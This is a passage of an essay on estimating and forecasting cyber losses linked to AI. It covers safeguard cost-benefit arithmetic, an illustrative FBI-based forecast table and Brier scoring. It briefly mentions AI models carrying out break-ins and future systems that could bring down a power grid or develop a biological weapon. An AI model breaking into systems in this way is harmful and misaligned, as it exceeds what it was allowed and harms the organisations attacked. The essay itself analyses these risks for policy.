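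As this example also shows, a break-in that changes what people expect AI models to do should usually change their forecast of losses too. But the engineers who train the models might learn more from the number of attempted break-ins per million tasks than from a dollar estimate, because they could measure that number within weeks and try to reduce it before anyone lost money.

### When rough numbers are enough

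A rough estimate can settle a decision if the amounts on the two sides are far enough apart. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, the economist Justin Wolfers (2026) considered whether America should slow AI development and add safeguards, given how much of its economy depends on AI succeeding. Investors have put trillions of dollars into AI, which he compared with only a year or two of GDP growth. He thought the possible benefits and harms of much more powerful AI should be measured in quadrillions (1 quadrillion is 1,000 trillion) or quintillions of dollars, so he didn't mind if investors lost trillions.

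Wolfers didn't show his working for the larger figures, but Jones's value of a life, $10 million, allows a rough check. At that value, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $80 quadrillion, so safeguards that cost investors $5 trillion would be worth it if they reduced the chance of extinction by more than about one in 16,000. That American value is probably too high for the world as a whole. At a tenth of it, the required reduction would be one in 1,600, which is still small compared with the risks many AI researchers have in mind.

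The calculation leaves out the benefits that a slowdown would delay. Wolfers expects those to be enormous as well, so the calculation is a better argument for ignoring investors' losses than for slowing down. To justify a slowdown, one would also have to estimate how much safer it would make people and how much they would lose by waiting. Jones makes a more limited claim. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that even a 1 percent probability of disaster, not just a 90 percent one, would justify economically large action.

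Wolfers said he was concerned less about the recent break-ins by AI models than about systems ten to 1,000 times more powerful, which could bring down a power grid or develop a biological weapon. For ordinary hacking, the costs and benefits of a safeguard are usually much closer together, so order-of-magnitude estimates are less likely to settle whether to buy it. If a destructive worm did $150 billion of damage, a safeguard that cost $10 billion a year and stopped every such worm would be worth buying if the yearly chance of one was above about 7 percent. In GovAI's survey, the report's estimates implied a chance of about 4 percent and the experts' estimates implied 38 percent, so the safeguard would be worth buying only if the experts were right.

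### A forecast that someone could check

A checkable forecast has to specify more than an amount. The example below, for added cyber losses in 2028, illustrates the format, and its figures are not a prediction.

| Part | Illustrative forecast |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Losses above the baseline that victims report to the FBI's complaint centre |
| Scope | Every type of crime in the centre's total, but no defence spending or unreported losses |
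| Date | Calendar year 2028 |
| Baseline | $35 billion |
| Central estimate | $10 billion above the baseline, about 0.03 percent of American GDP |
| 80 percent range | From $2 billion below the baseline to $25 billion above it |
| Condition | By 30 June 2027, anyone can download an AI model that completes the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test |
| Data source | The first edition of the FBI's annual report for 2028 |

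The baseline assumes that reported losses grow by about 18 percent a year from nearly $21 billion in 2025. They had grown by about 27 percent a year since 2022, so the forecaster would have to explain why growth would slow without further help from AI. This assumption is the weakest part of the forecast. If the FBI reports $45 billion, a sceptic could reply that losses would have reached that level anyway. The forecaster could ask the sceptic to publish a baseline now, so that at least neither side could choose one after seeing the result.

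If no downloadable model passes the test in time, nobody should score the forecast. Conditions can also help when a warning changes the outcome. A commenter on the LessWrong post raised this problem about short selling, where it may be hard to profit from predicting a disaster if the prediction helps to prevent it. Similarly, if a warning persuades firms to strengthen their defences and losses stay at $35 billion, the forecaster will look wrong even though the warning was useful. A forecaster can reduce this risk by giving one estimate for weak defences and another for strong ones.

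Fraud makes up most of the FBI's total. Someone who cared only about break-ins could use the same format with a narrower count, such as the number of organisations that report ransomware attacks, but the number would no longer be tied to total cost.

The forecast is easier to score as a yes-or-no question: if the condition holds, will the FBI report losses of more than $40 billion for 2028? The illustrative range implies a probability of about 70 percent, while a sceptic might say 20 percent. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better.

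| Forecaster | Probability of yes | Score if losses exceed $40 billion | Score if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 70% | (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 | (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 |
| Sceptic | 20% | (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 | (0 − 0.2)² = 0.04 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The score discourages exaggeration in either direction. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but announces *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term doesn't depend on *q*, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 70 percent and says so expects a score of 0.21. Announcing 95 percent to attract attention worsens the expected score to about 0.27. Being scored gives people a better reason to be restrained than merely stating a number does, provided that somebody keeps the scores and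 the forecasters care about them.

One question isn't enough to identify the better forecaster. If the true probability is 70 percent, the sceptic will get the better score 30 percent of the time. On ten independent questions with the same probabilities, the sceptic would get the better overall score only about 5 percent of the time. Forecasters could partly reduce the role of luck by answering questions about several kinds of loss each year, though the outcomes would not be fully independent.

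Forecasters could give probabilities for losses above $35 billion, $45 billion and $60 billion, which would test the whole range rather than one point in it. This works less well for disasters. If one forecaster gives a trillion-dollar attack a yearly chance of 0.1 percent and another gives it 1 percent, their expected losses are $1 billion and $10 billion a year, so they might support very different policies. But in a year without such an attack, their Brier scores would differ by only about 0.0001.
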